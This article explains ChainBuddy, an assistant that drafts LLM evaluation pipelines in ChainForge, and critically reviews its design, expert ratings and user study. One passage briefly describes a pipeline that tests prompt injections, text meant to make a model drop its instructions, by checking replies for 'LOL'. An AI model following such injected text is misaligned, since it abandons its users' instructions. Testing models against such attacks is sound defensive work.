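# ChainBuddy: an AI assistant for building LLM evaluation pipelines

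## What an LLM evaluation pipeline is, and why it is hard to start one

ChainBuddy is an AI assistant that builds tests for large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4o and Claude, which produce text in response to a prompt. A user describes in a chat what they want to find out, such as which of several prompts produces the best tweets, and ChainBuddy returns a first working version of a test. It runs inside ChainForge, an open-source visual tool for comparing prompts and models. Jingyue Zhang and Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal posted the work as a preprint in September 2024 and published it in 2025 at CHI, a leading academic conference on human-computer interaction.

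Arawjo had earlier led the development of ChainForge. His profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists him as an assistant professor of computer science and operations research with a doctorate in information science from Cornell. The page also includes an apparently early abstract of the ChainBuddy work, which reports that users found the task less demanding and felt more confident. The abstract does not mention over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or inadequate, which Zhang and Arawjo warned about in a later version.

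### Why one good answer shows little

A developer who writes a prompt for a tweet-writing tool will often try it once and judge it by the answer. But an LLM usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a good tweet one time and an overlong one the next. The answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, the text that the tool's user pastes in, and the choice of model. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a single response as anecdotal evidence about how a model behaves.

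That evidence is weak. Suppose a prompt produces an overlong tweet one time in five. A single trial then has an 80% chance of looking fine. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* in a row look fine is 0.8 to the power *n*, which is still about 11% after ten trials. The developer needs 14 clean trials before that chance drops below 5%. This example involves only one prompt, one model and a fault that is easy to see. Comparing two prompts takes more trials, because chance affects the results of both.

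### The parts of a pipeline

An evaluation pipeline is a connected set of steps that feeds inputs and prompts to one or more LLMs and scores the outputs. In ChainForge, users build one on a canvas by placing boxes, called nodes, and drawing lines between them to show where the data goes. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) compared the interface to Yahoo Pipes, an older web service that also had users connect boxes with lines.

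Suppose a developer wants to turn long paragraphs into tweets of at most 144 characters, and has two candidate prompts but cannot decide between two models. The pipeline begins with an input node holding three sample paragraphs. A second node holds the two prompts as templates, meaning that each has a named gap, which ChainForge marks with curly brackets. The first template might read "Summarise this text as a tweet: {paragraph}", and the second "Summarise this text as a tweet of at most 144 characters: {paragraph}".

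A line connects the sample paragraphs to the gap, and ChainForge puts each paragraph into each template, making six complete prompts. The query node, which ChainForge calls the Prompt Node, sends all six to both models and collects the answers. An evaluator node then scores each answer, in this example by checking its length, and a plot node, called the Vis Node, charts the scores.

The number of outputs is a simple product:

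paragraphs × templates × models × responses per prompt = 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12

The last factor is the number of responses the user requests from each model for the same prompt. Requesting several shows how much the responses vary by chance. The product grows quickly. With ten paragraphs and three responses per prompt, the same two templates and two models give 120 tweets. Few people will read that many attentively, so the user has to rely mostly on the evaluator to assess them.

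Passing whole templates to the query node as if they were ordinary inputs is called template chaining. The query node's own template here is just a gap, {prompt}. ChainForge fills {prompt} with one of the two summarising templates, then fills that template's gap, {paragraph}, with one of the three texts. The *ChainForge* paper presents this as an extension of "AI chains", an earlier technique in which the output of one LLM call becomes the input of the next, but here the nesting happens before any model answers. Template chaining makes the prompt another variable, so the user can compare prompts with the same chart that compares models, without setting up a separate query node for each wording.

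The choice of variable to plot matters a good deal. The following table shows how many tweets stayed within the limit. The counts are invented, but a test of this size could easily produce them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt that states the limit | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Both prompts | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 12 |

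A chart grouped by model shows a tie, with four successes out of six for each. Grouped by prompt, the same 12 outputs put the prompt that states the limit ahead, by five successes to three. A developer choosing between the prompts who looked only at the first chart would conclude that neither was better. The lead is small, though. If the eight successes were distributed at random among the 12 outputs, the prompt that states the limit would get five or more of them about 27% of the time. The pipeline is sound, but the developer needs to test more paragraphs to choose a prompt.

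### Code evaluators and LLM scorers

ChainForge offers two ways to score an output automatically. One is a code evaluator, a short Python function that receives the output and returns a value. A single comparison, `len(response.text) <= 144`, is enough to check the length limit. It returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute. In the screenshot that Willison posted, the pipeline tests prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to make a model drop its instructions and follow new ones. The evaluator checks whether the reply contains "LOL", and a bar chart compares how often the attack succeeded on different models.

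A code-based check is only as good as its rule. If a model puts "Here is your tweet:" before an otherwise fine tweet, the function counts those extra characters and may fail it. No simple function can measure whether a tweet is catchy.

To judge tone, politeness or style, which code handles badly, the user needs an LLM scorer, a node that sends each output to an LLM with a written criterion ("Rate from 1 to 5 how catchy this tweet is") and records the verdict. Its weakness is that the judge is the same type of model as those being tested. Shreya Shankar and colleagues, including Arawjo, write in the abstract of *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that evaluators generated by LLMs inherit all the problems of the LLMs they evaluate, so people have to check the evaluators too. This applies to scoring code written by an LLM as well as to scoring prompts.

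In the tweet example, a careful developer would check the limit with code and score catchiness with an LLM. They would also read a handful of tweets to see whether they agree with the LLM's scores.

### The blank page problem

None of these steps is difficult once somebody has laid it out, but many users who want to test an LLM struggle to know where to start. Zhang and Arawjo call this the "blank page problem."

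Starting an evaluation pipeline is hard for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is not knowing the interface. A newcomer to ChainForge does not know that a node for template chaining can hold prompts, or that an evaluator goes after the query node. A tutorial or worked example can fix this in minutes. The second is not knowing what a good test would be, including which inputs are typical, which are awkward enough to be revealing, what counts as success, and how many outputs are enough. Someone can know the whole interface and still be unable to answer these questions for their own project.

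The user study in the *ChainForge* paper gives some idea of how serious the second difficulty is. Arawjo and colleagues had 21 people use the tool in the lab for 75 minutes each and interviewed eight others. Many found it effective for choosing models, revising prompts and testing hypotheses, so they were evidently able to get past the interface. But about half of the participants never moved beyond what the paper calls opportunistic exploration, in which a person tries a few prompts and inputs, looks at the answers and changes course quickly.

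The paper distinguishes this from two later modes of work. In limited evaluation, users begin to build a systematic test but keep it small. In iterative refinement, they already have a prompt and a way to score it, and adjust the details. Users found it hard to move from the first mode to the others, and even some of the experts had trouble "scaling up" their tests from a few examples to many. Arawjo and colleagues concluded that tools needed to do more to help users conceptualise and plan evaluations, and ChainBuddy later set out to meet much the same need.

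These numbers support only limited conclusions. Seventy-five minutes is a short time to learn a tool and design an experiment with it, and some of those who stayed in exploration might have moved on with another hour. Exploration is also a sensible way to start on a vague question. Lack of time and inexperience less easily explain why some experts had trouble scaling up.

A slightly older study found much the same habit among people with no AI background. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked whether such people could design prompts for a chatbot, and gave them BotDesigner, a prototype tool that supported systematic testing. Participants still explored prompts opportunistically, which suggests that having such a tool is not enough to make people test systematically. They also tended to generalise too far from the little they had seen, which is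 the mistake that the 0.8-to-the-power-*n* calculation describes. And they wrongly expected instructions to work on a model as they do on people.

Writing prompts was also hard for people who were given a way to test the results. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions who wrote prompts to make a model produce code. The experiment automatically checked whether the code was correct, so the students did not have to devise an evaluator. They still struggled to write and edit their prompts, even for problems at their own skill level. A reliable score is useful, but the user still has to work out what to change.

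These findings date from 2023 and 2024 and reflect the models of those years. Later models handle clumsy instructions better, so repeating the experiment with beginning programmers might well give different results today. The habit of judging a model by a few examples is less likely to have changed, because it comes from the people doing the testing, and a model that usually answers well gives them less reason to test further.

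More experienced people had this problem too. In November 2024, two months after the ChainBuddy preprint, Willison wrote that he was still "on the hunt" for good ways to run evaluations on prompts.

Another difficulty in starting a pipeline, which more planning does not remove, is what Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift in the abstract on Mila's page. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. The tweet developer may start with length and catchiness, read six results, and only then notice that one model fills every tweet with hashtags. The developer then adds "no more than one hashtag", a criterion that would not have occurred to them in advance. Some criteria seem to depend on the outputs a person has seen. If so, nobody can write a complete specification of a good test before running one, and a rough first pipeline is worth having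 even when parts of it are wrong, provided the user revises it.

### AutoLLMOps

ChainBuddy writes a first draft of the pipeline for the user. It asks a few questions about the user's goal, and then a group of LLMs with separate roles produces the inputs, templates, evaluators and the connections between them. Zhang and Arawjo tried it out with 12 participants. They place it in an emerging research area they call AutoLLMOps, meaning AI assistance for designing and implementing LLM pipelines.

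The name recalls AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning, in which software searches for a suitable model and settings on a user's behalf. The comparison only partly holds, because an AutoML system typically starts with a set of data and a score to maximise, whereas a ChainBuddy user may arrive with one sentence and no data. The assistant then has to make up the sample paragraphs and decide what to measure. A poor evaluator can be hard to notice, since the pipeline still runs and produces a chart.

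The term "LLMOps" is also broader than what ChainBuddy does, since it usually includes deploying an LLM application and monitoring it in daily use. ChainBuddy only produces a draft pipeline, which the user then runs and edits in ChainForge.

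## How ChainBuddy turns a vague request into a pipeline

ChainBuddy appears as a chat box in the bottom-left corner of ChainForge. The user types a goal, answers some questions about it and presses a green button, and a pipeline appears on the canvas 10 to 20 seconds later. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025) describes a system with two parts. The first is an LLM that talks with the user and records what they want. The second is a group of agents that start work only when the user presses the button. Each agent is an LLM with one role and its own instructions, and the agents pass structured data to one another.

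### Asking before building

The front-end agent gathers requirements by asking three kinds of question. Goal clarification questions are about what the user is trying to achieve and why. Requirements exploration questions cover specific needs and constraints, such as a length limit. Disambiguation questions address anything unclear, including contradictions between the goal and the requirements. A user who asked for very short tweets that keep every detail of the original might have to say whether brevity or detail matters more. Throughout the conversation, the agent updates a record of the main goal, the requirements so far and any other preferences.

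ChainBuddy asks its questions in a form, up to three at a time, with an answer box under each. Users can skip any question or write freely in the chat instead. They can end the questioning at any point by clicking the green button.

Zhang and Arawjo settled on this form after informal pilot tests. A single prompt usually held too little information to produce a detailed pipeline that met the user's needs. They then tried an agent that kept asking questions with no limit. Users found it slow and stressful because they felt they had to answer everything, and some struggled to reply naturally. The agent's messages were also long or packed several questions together. A form makes questions easier to skip, since leaving a box empty is less awkward than ignoring a question in a conversation. Asking questions first also saves money and time, because a chat reply costs little compared with running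 the agents that build the pipeline.

Six of the 12 participants in the later user study said the questions organised their thinking. One said that they sometimes knew exactly what they wanted but did not put it all in the prompt. Another was glad to answer question by question "instead of having just to blurt it all out". For some, the questions also brought up new ideas, which helped with the harder half of the blank page problem, working out what a good test would be. One participant recalled thinking, "Oh, it's true, I can do this."

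Four participants thought the questioning could become excessive and suggested a limit on the number of rounds or some guidance on when they had said enough. One feared that too many details would make the result "too rigid". Another expected to contradict themselves if the questions continued. A third wanted an indicator of how much the system had understood. The form limits each round to three questions, but the user still has to decide when to stop, and a newcomer has little basis for that decision.

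There is little evidence that the questions improve the pipelines. The study compared ChainForge with and without the whole assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the generated pipeline. The expert ratings don't show the effect of the questions either, because Zhang and Arawjo skipped them when producing the pipelines that the experts rated. The only support for asking questions comes from the pilots and participants' comments.

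### InstructPipe, which asks nothing

*InstructPipe* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes an assistant that builds a pipeline without asking the user questions. It works in Visual Blocks, a visual tool for building machine-learning pipelines. One pipeline in the study puts virtual sunglasses on the user's face in a webcam picture. The user writes one instruction and tags it as language, visual or multimodal. An LLM then picks the nodes likely to be useful from a library of 27, and a second LLM step writes a short pseudocode version of the pipeline. A conventional program turns the pseudocode into nodes and the lines between them.

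Zhou and colleagues tested InstructPipe on 48 pipelines that people had built and captioned at a workshop, using the captions as instructions. They counted the nodes and connections that a user would have to add or delete to finish each pipeline. Starting from InstructPipe's version took on average 18.9% as many changes as starting from an empty canvas. InstructPipe generated only seven of the 48 pipelines completely in all six trials, though it completed 38 at least once.

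In a study with 16 novices, InstructPipe significantly reduced five of six kinds of workload, but not mental demand. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to debugging, switching between text and diagrams, and writing the instruction. One participant, a self-described visual thinker, found it hard to put every detail of a pipeline into one short prompt before seeing any of it.

The researchers had the same difficulty. One of their own captions was "Edit an image by updating the image caption", and neither it nor a second caption for the same pipeline produced a complete result in any trial. Another member of the team then wrote a much more explicit instruction, which produced a better result. However, the last step did not use the original image, because the new instruction did not include this requirement.

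Zhou and colleagues conclude that instructions may not be the best way to tell an AI system what to build. ChainBuddy's form, which asks users questions, is one alternative, and users reported lower mental demand with the assistant than without it. But the two studies used different tools, tasks and models, so this is weak evidence that the questions made the difference.

### The plan

Zhang and Arawjo show how the agents work by following one request through all of them. In this request, a user wants to compare prompts that turn long paragraphs into catchy tweets of at most 144 characters.

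The request goes first to the planner agent. Its instructions list the ChainForge nodes it may use, what each one does, and which nodes can connect to which. They also direct it to plan the pipeline in layers that run from left to right. An input layer holds fixed data, one or more middle layers fill in templates and query models, and an evaluation layer scores the results. For the tweet request, the planner produces four layers. The first holds the paragraphs, the second holds the candidate prompts, the third sends the completed prompts to the models, and the fourth evaluates the tweets.

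The order matters because each layer depends on the earlier ones. An agent needs to know what kind of text will fill a prompt template's placeholder before writing the template, and what kind of answer to expect before writing an evaluator.

The planner then drafts an example of each node as a sketch, which the agents that build the nodes do not have to follow. Its draft of the input node contains three sample paragraphs, one of which opens with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and would be a poor test of a tweet writer.

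Zhang and Arawjo originally also gave the planner few-shot examples, which are solved cases that a developer puts in a prompt for the model to imitate. In testing, the model imitated them too closely. For instance, it would always choose to evaluate two models, or use particular input data, whatever the user had asked for. Copying does little harm when examples only show a format, but the number of models and the choice of inputs are part of the experiment, so a user with a different question would have received a test that didn't fit it. Zhang and Arawjo therefore removed the examples from the planner's prompt. InstructPipe kept few-shot examples in the prompts for both of its LLM steps, and Zhou and colleagues list the bias that such examples cause as a problem for future work.

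### The variable trace

The plan ends with the variable trace, which lists every variable in the pipeline, the node that creates it, and the nodes that use it. For the tweet request, the trace has three entries.

| Variable | Created by | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| {long_paragraph} | First text node, with the paragraphs | Second text node, with the prompt templates |
| {prompt_template_tweet} | Second text node | Query node |
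| {tweet_response} | Query node | Code evaluator and LLM scorer |

Template chaining is the main reason for keeping this list. It uses two names where a simpler pipeline has only one to match, {long_paragraph} in the templates and {prompt_template_tweet} in the query node, and both must be correct for ChainForge.

Someone building the pipeline by hand can see on the screen both the placeholder in a template and the name a connection uses for it. ChainBuddy divides this work among agents, so one might easily write "Turn this into a catchy tweet: {paragraph}" while another connects the paragraphs to a placeholder called {long_paragraph}. The templates would then never receive the paragraphs. The trace gives all the agents the same names to use, but it doesn't show whether the paragraphs are long enough or the templates different enough for a useful comparison.

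### Filling in the nodes

The planner's output goes into a shared store. From there, each of the next agents collects the tasks for its own type of node.

The text agent, which Zhang and Arawjo call the TextFields agent, writes the sample paragraphs for the first text node and the alternative prompts for the second, and makes sure that the variables have the right curly brackets. Zhang and Arawjo suggest that a future version could let such an agent ask the user a question when the request is still vague. They note that this might reduce the effort saved, since some participants already wanted the questions to stop sooner.

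The prompt agent sets up the query node and chooses which LLMs it will query, such as GPT-4 and Claude.

The evaluator agent has the hardest job because it must decide what counts as a good answer. It receives the user's requirements, example prompts from the earlier agents and some possible responses. Its instructions are to identify the criteria first and then choose a type of evaluator for each, using Python code for objective criteria such as length or correctness and an LLM scorer for subjective ones such as tone or style. The number of evaluators depends on the number of criteria. The tweet request has one criterion of each kind, a character limit and catchiness, so the agent produces one code evaluator and one LLM scorer.

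Giving this agent the user's own requirements is a useful precaution. In this example, the planner's short description of the evaluation layer covers only the character limit, so an agent working from that description alone could have left out catchiness.

The rule for choosing between code and an LLM is sensible, but code can't always check correctness as easily as length. In another of Zhang and Arawjo's examples, a user wants to know whether giving a model different personas changes its answer to a difficult mathematics question. ChainBuddy chose the Gaussian integral, whose value is the square root of pi, and wrote code that searches each answer for that value. A model can write this number as a symbol, in words or as 1.772, and a search that misses one of these forms will mark a right answer wrong. Zhang and Arawjo point out that the user can add more patterns to the search. The user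 first has to read the answers and notice that the search misses some forms.

The evaluator agent cannot detect this itself because it writes its checks before the pipeline has run, based on guesses about how the models will respond. Shankar and colleagues found that people often discover their criteria only by reading real outputs, which don't exist yet at this stage.

### Connecting the nodes

The edge agent takes the variable trace and the finished nodes and writes a list of connections. Each entry lists the start node, the end node and the named gap that the connection fills. For the tweet pipeline, the first entry connects the paragraphs to the {long_paragraph} gap in the templates. The layout agent then arranges the nodes on the canvas from left to right. ChainBuddy merges everything with the default settings for each node type into a single file, which ChainForge opens as an ordinary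 pipeline.

These last two steps need little judgement and may not need an LLM. InstructPipe does the equivalent work with a conventional program, which arranges the nodes using a standard search algorithm. ChainBuddy's layouts were sometimes untidy, and Zhang and Arawjo moved some nodes by hand before showing pipelines to the expert raters.

InstructPipe also leaves more for the user to fill in than ChainBuddy does. It mostly produces the structure of a pipeline and leaves each node's settings at their defaults, partly to save tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. The full file for one sample pipeline took about 2,800 tokens, while the pseudocode took 123. ChainBuddy's agents also write the sample data, the prompts and the scoring code, so the user can run the pipeline straight away but has much more to check.

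The first preprint, from September 2024, describes one more agent, a reviewer that could request a new plan. Zhang and Arawjo switched it off for the user study because it was slow. The published version leaves it out and has no separate agent that compares the finished pipeline with the request, so the user is the first to check whether they match.

ChainBuddy used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for all the agents behind it. InstructPipe used the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Zhang and Arawjo gave each agent a single task, which they expected to make the system more efficient and accurate. They also noted that using smaller models for the simpler tasks could save money, although the prototype did not do this. Models have become far more capable since 2024. A single model might now write the whole pipeline in one go, or review it quickly enough to make the reviewer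 agent practical, but the system would still need to find out what the user wants.

### What the prototype cannot do

The published system can build pipelines from only five types of node: text fields, the query node, the code evaluator, the LLM scorer and the plot node. Zhang and Arawjo removed the plot node for the user study. ChainForge has many others, including a table node for spreadsheets and nodes that join or split text. The missing table node is probably the most serious gap. A developer who already has 200 correctly labeled customer emails cannot import them through the chat, even though they would make excellent test data. Zhang and Arawjo plan to add data imports.

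ChainBuddy also cannot edit an existing pipeline. If the result is wrong, the user can change it by hand or ask for a new one. Some people in the pilots wanted to keep chatting with ChainBuddy to revise or extend its pipeline, and a few participants in the later study also wanted help with editing. Zhang and Arawjo wanted this feature too, but judged it too complex for a single paper.

Many users would need the most help with editing. Once the tweet developer has noticed the unwanted hashtags in the first results, they know what to add to the test, but the assistant cannot add it. If they ask for a new pipeline with the new criterion, its paragraphs and prompts might also be different, and the developer could not compare the new scores with the old ones.

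It is unclear whether ChainBuddy has ever reached ordinary ChainForge users. It does not appear in ChainForge's *Releases* (2025), the project's log of public versions, through version 0.3.6 of May 2025, but release notes can leave things out and a later version may have added it. Zhang and Arawjo planned a follow-up study "post-deployment", which suggests that they had not yet released ChainBuddy when the paper appeared.

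The log does list smaller AI features. By April 2024, ChainForge could generate code inside a single code evaluator, and a version from December 2024 can create a table of data from a prompt. These features help users who already know which node they need.

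## Whether the pipelines are good and whether they help users

Zhang and Arawjo first gave ChainBuddy 27 written requests and paid experts to grade the pipelines it built, with no user involved. They then watched 12 people build pipelines with and without the assistant, had experts grade those pipelines too, and asked the participants how well they had done. Users can improve or worsen ChainBuddy's draft and can misjudge the result, so good results on one of these measures do not guarantee good results on the others.

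### Grading ChainBuddy's own work

Arawjo, who had not programmed the system, wrote all 27 requests without knowing how it would perform on them. But he chose requests that the prototype's few nodes should be able to handle, so none needed a spreadsheet of correct answers. The grades therefore apply only to requests within ChainBuddy's limits, and ordinary users would sometimes make requests beyond them.

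The requests covered the three broad uses identified in the earlier *ChainForge* study: prompt engineering (writing and comparing prompts), auditing (checking models for errors, bias or unsafe answers), and data processing (using a model to clean, generate or extract data). Each use had three subtasks, with three requests per subtask. One request was to test models on trivia questions, and another was to find out when models refuse to answer.

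Zhang and Arawjo recruited six raters from an AI research institute and paid each 75 Canadian dollars for 75 minutes. All had experience with LLMs and prompt engineering, and they rated their own Python skills 4 or 5 out of 5, which mattered for judging the code evaluators. Each rater graded nine pipelines, one from each subtask, and two raters graded each pipeline independently.

On the 1-to-5 scale, a 5 meant a great starting point that needed no fixes, and a 4 meant one or two minor issues. A 3 meant a good starting point, but with at least one significant problem or missing feature. A 2 meant a significant misunderstanding or error, and a 1 meant the pipeline did not fit the request at all.

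The mean grade was 4.09, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the typical pipeline needed only small repairs. The individual grades in the paper's appendix are less reassuring. At least one of the two raters gave 12 of the 27 pipelines a 3 or lower, meaning they saw a significant problem, though both raters gave grades that low to only two pipelines. The raters were also sometimes generous, as both gave a 5 to two pipelines even though the comments included requests for changes, such as longer sample paragraphs.

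The appendix also makes it possible to compare the categories.

| Category | Mean score for each subtask | Category mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | Comparing models 4.33, comparing prompts 4.17, testing one prompt on many inputs 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Auditing | Accuracy 4.33, bias 4.00, ethics and safety 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Data processing | Cleaning data 4.33, generating data 4.17, extracting entities 3.00 | 3.83 |

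Zhang and Arawjo found no significant difference between the three categories (p = 0.42). Data processing comes last only because of entity extraction (picking out things such as names, dates and places from a text). The other two data-processing subtasks average 4.25.

At least one rater found serious faults in each of the three entity-extraction pipelines. The worst was meant to extract dates and locations from models' answers to a historical question. Both raters gave it a 2, because the prompt template did not fit the request and the evaluation was wrong or would not work on other answers. Another was supposed to compare how different models write about famous inventors, but it did not query different models. The third had to find public figures in tweets while ignoring hashtags. Its code evaluator was too strict, and its chart appeared empty.

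Three requests are too few to prove a general weakness, and the lowest of nine subtasks will always look somewhat bad. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that a text can refer to one person or date in several ways, and a code check can easily miss some of them, as with the search for the square root of pi.

### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and Arawjo measured agreement between the raters with weighted kappa, a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters reached 0.17, which is usually described as "slight" agreement.

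Kappa is low here even though the two grades were within one point of each other for 22 of the 27 pipelines. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that this can happen even when raters mostly agree. When most scores fall into a few categories, raters will often agree by chance, and here 40 of the 54 grades were a 4 or a 5. If someone randomly reassigned one set of 27 grades among the pipelines, about 20 pairs would still be within a point, only about two fewer than the 22 observed.

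The overall mean is therefore more trustworthy than any single pipeline's score. One request supplied a prompt for shortening wordy sentences and asked for a test on many inputs. One rater gave the resulting pipeline a 5, and the other gave it a 2 because of what looked like a structural fault in the template chaining. The average, 3.5, reflects neither rater's opinion. Some disagreements were about what makes a good test. One rater found the evaluation of some video-game dialogue extensive and appropriate, while the other thought it "feels bloated", with too many evaluators and too few inputs.

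Evaluators were the weakest part of the pipelines, with faults in 14 of the 27. When asked to compare answers to a mathematics question in English, German and Russian, ChainBuddy produced a check that covered only the Russian ones. In another pipeline, it went against its instructions and used an LLM scorer to check whether an output was valid JSON, a data format that code can check exactly.

The raters also commented that the charts for six pipelines should plot a different variable. Plotting the wrong variable can hide a real difference, as in the tweet example.

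A current model would probably avoid some of these faults. The technical evaluation shows that the experts mostly liked the pipelines, but it didn't compare ChainBuddy with another system, so it cannot show that a group of agents builds better pipelines than a single LLM would.

### The user study

Each of the 12 participants completed one task with ChainBuddy (the assisted condition) and one in plain ChainForge (the unassisted condition), with 12 minutes for each. One task involved emails, the other involved turning long paragraphs into tweets, and both required comparing prompts. Zhang and Arawjo varied which task and which condition came first so that practice would not always favour the same condition.

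Before starting, everyone followed a tutorial in which they built a pipeline about ingredients and the dishes one can make from them. It included template chaining, and the solutions to both tasks had a similar structure. Zhang and Arawjo left ChainBuddy out of the tutorial and showed it to participants only just before the assisted task, so that people who began without it would be less likely to guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly.

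Twelve participants is a small sample, but Caine's *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* found that it was the most common size among papers at the 2014 conference. Having each person work in both conditions removes some of the noise from differences in skill. The reported gender counts add up to 13 instead of 12, which doesn't affect the comparison between conditions but leaves some doubt about who took part.

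### What people built

The participants produced 12 pipelines in each condition. Two experts rated each pipeline without knowing its condition, giving 24 ratings per condition. The assisted pipelines scored significantly higher (Mann-Whitney U = 108, p < 0.001).

The U statistic comes from a simple count. Take every assisted rating and compare it with every unassisted rating, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 comparisons. Count the comparisons that the unassisted rating wins, with each tie as half a win. The total is 108, so the assisted ratings won the rest:

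(576 − 108) / 576 = 468 / 576 ≈ 0.81

An assisted rating picked at random is therefore higher than a randomly picked unassisted one about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. If the conditions did not differ, the figure would be 50%. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, describes a common rule of thumb that treats 71% or more as a large effect, but warns that such labels do not show whether a difference matters in practice. The 81% also does not measure how many points higher the assisted ratings were.

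Agreement between these raters was "fair", with a kappa of 0.388. Geijer and colleagues point out that kappa depends so heavily on the spread of scores that values from different datasets are hard to compare. Greater variation tends to raise kappa, and these pipelines probably varied more in quality because they came from two very different conditions. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that these raters were more careful than those in the technical evaluation.

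The Mann-Whitney test assumes that all 48 ratings are independent, but they came from 12 people, each of whom made two pipelines that two experts rated. Treating two ratings of one pipeline as ratings of two different pipelines is a form of pseudoreplication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) describes how this artificially inflates the sample size, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

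Zhang and Arawjo checked for this by averaging the two ratings of each pipeline, which leaves 12 scores per condition. The difference remained significant (p = 0.001). Because the same people worked in both conditions, a paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, would suit the design better than the unpaired test they used. But if skilled people tend to do well in both conditions, ignoring the pairing usually makes a difference harder to detect, so the unpaired test probably didn't create this difference.

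The raters may sometimes have guessed which condition a pipeline came from, a possible flaw that no recalculation can fix. ChainBuddy gives its nodes descriptive titles and often adds evaluators that a newcomer would not write. An expert who noticed this pattern could have unintentionally favoured or penalised the generated pipelines.

A simpler, less subjective measure also favored ChainBuddy. Both tasks asked participants to compare prompts, so Zhang and Arawjo checked whether each finished pipeline explicitly compared two. Eleven of the 12 pipelines built with ChainBuddy did, against four of the 12 built without it. The one failure with ChainBuddy began with a mistake by the assistant that the participant did not correct.

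The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few participants. Given the totals, at least seven participants succeeded only with the assistant, and at most one succeeded only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur less than 4% of the time.

Eight people failed without help, even though a tutorial had just shown them the solution in another setting. Some may have needed more than 12 minutes, and a participant who explored one prompt carefully would also have failed this check. Still, the task required a comparison, and most unassisted pipelines could not provide one.

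Pipelines built with and without the assistant had similar numbers of nodes, but those built with it had more types of node, mainly because they had more evaluators. The paper gives the median number of types as two with the assistant and three without it. These medians appear to be reversed, since they contradict both the statistical model and the surrounding text.

Only one participant added a code evaluator without the assistant. Zhang and Arawjo suggest that some participants could not write the Python code, since the study did not select people for programming skill. ChainBuddy removes this obstacle, but the experts in the technical evaluation found most faults in the evaluators. A participant who cannot write the code will probably also find it hard to check, so adding evaluators does not necessarily improve the measurements.

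The study also cannot show whether a gallery of ready-made pipelines or a general chatbot would have helped as much as ChainBuddy, because the baseline was ChainForge with no assistant. Both tasks were prompt comparisons, which the prototype handled well in the technical evaluation, with a mean of 4.17. The tweet task also closely resembles the request that Zhang and Arawjo use to explain how the agents work. A study of entity extraction might have shown a much smaller benefit. Experienced ChainForge users might also gain less, as Zhang and Arawjo acknowledge.

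The ratings also don't show that participants became better at designing tests. Most of them kept the structure ChainBuddy gave them, so the experts were again largely grading ChainBuddy's work, this time on two tasks and with a person in charge. ChainBuddy's help may still be enough for someone who only needs a usable pipeline.

### How people thought they did

After each task, participants answered questions about the interface and questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Zhang and Arawjo analysed the answers with a statistical model that accounted for the task, the order and differences between individuals.

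Participants rated the work 0.91 points less mentally demanding and 1.08 points less physically demanding with the assistant (p = 0.01 for both). The physical demand was mostly typing, clicking and dragging, which ChainBuddy largely does for the user. The drop in mental demand is more interesting, because deciding what to test is the harder part of the blank page problem. One participant said in an interview that without the assistant it was "pretty hard to think on my own" about making and arranging pipelines.

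They also rated their confidence half a point higher with ChainBuddy (p = 0.04), but this evidence is weaker. The questionnaires had about ten questions, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if the assistant affected none of the answers. Participants also knew when they were using the assistant, unlike the experts who rated the pipelines. Ten of the 12 said it exceeded their expectations, and this surprise may have influenced their other answers.

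A few people can noticeably affect the results, as the ease-of-use ratings show. Eleven participants gave the assisted condition the top score of 5, and one gave it a 4. Almost everyone also rated the unassisted condition 4 or higher, but two people rated it 1 and 2. Both had used ChainBuddy first and then done the tweet task without it, an order that only one other participant experienced. That task required them to supply long paragraphs, which the assistant could have written. One of the two set up a query node to generate them instead. Zhang and Arawjo suggest that these participants missed the assistant, but they also say that such effects may be random noise.

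Overall, ChainBuddy did not make people significantly faster. Order had a borderline effect, as people who used the assistant second reported finishing sooner, after 357 seconds on average compared with 610. The times record when participants said they were done, which depends partly on how much they wanted to achieve. With the assistant, participants also spent time waiting for the pipeline and then reading, running and revising it. Some said the assistant let them take their analysis further in the same time. Several said it made their work faster, but the timings do not confirm this.

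Participants rated their success similarly with and without the assistant, except on the tweet task. According to the first preprint, they felt less successful at that task without the assistant (p = 0.01). Each person did each task only once, so this result compares different people, about six in each condition, and some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. Participants also rated themselves higher on the email task than on the tweet task, but only when the email task came second, which may reflect practice.

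The experts saw a much larger difference between the conditions than most participants did. One participant saw no significant difference in success rate or solution and said that "it was just faster with ChainBuddy". Yet only a third of the unassisted pipelines made the comparison the task required. Zhang and Arawjo liken this gap between the participants' and experts' judgments to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate how well they have done.

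## Whether users over-rely on the pipelines

ChainBuddy led to better pipelines, but Zhang and Arawjo warn that people may over-rely on it and accept wrong or inadequate output. In the tweet example, a developer would over-rely on ChainBuddy if its length check marked good tweets as failing and they still used the scores to choose a prompt.

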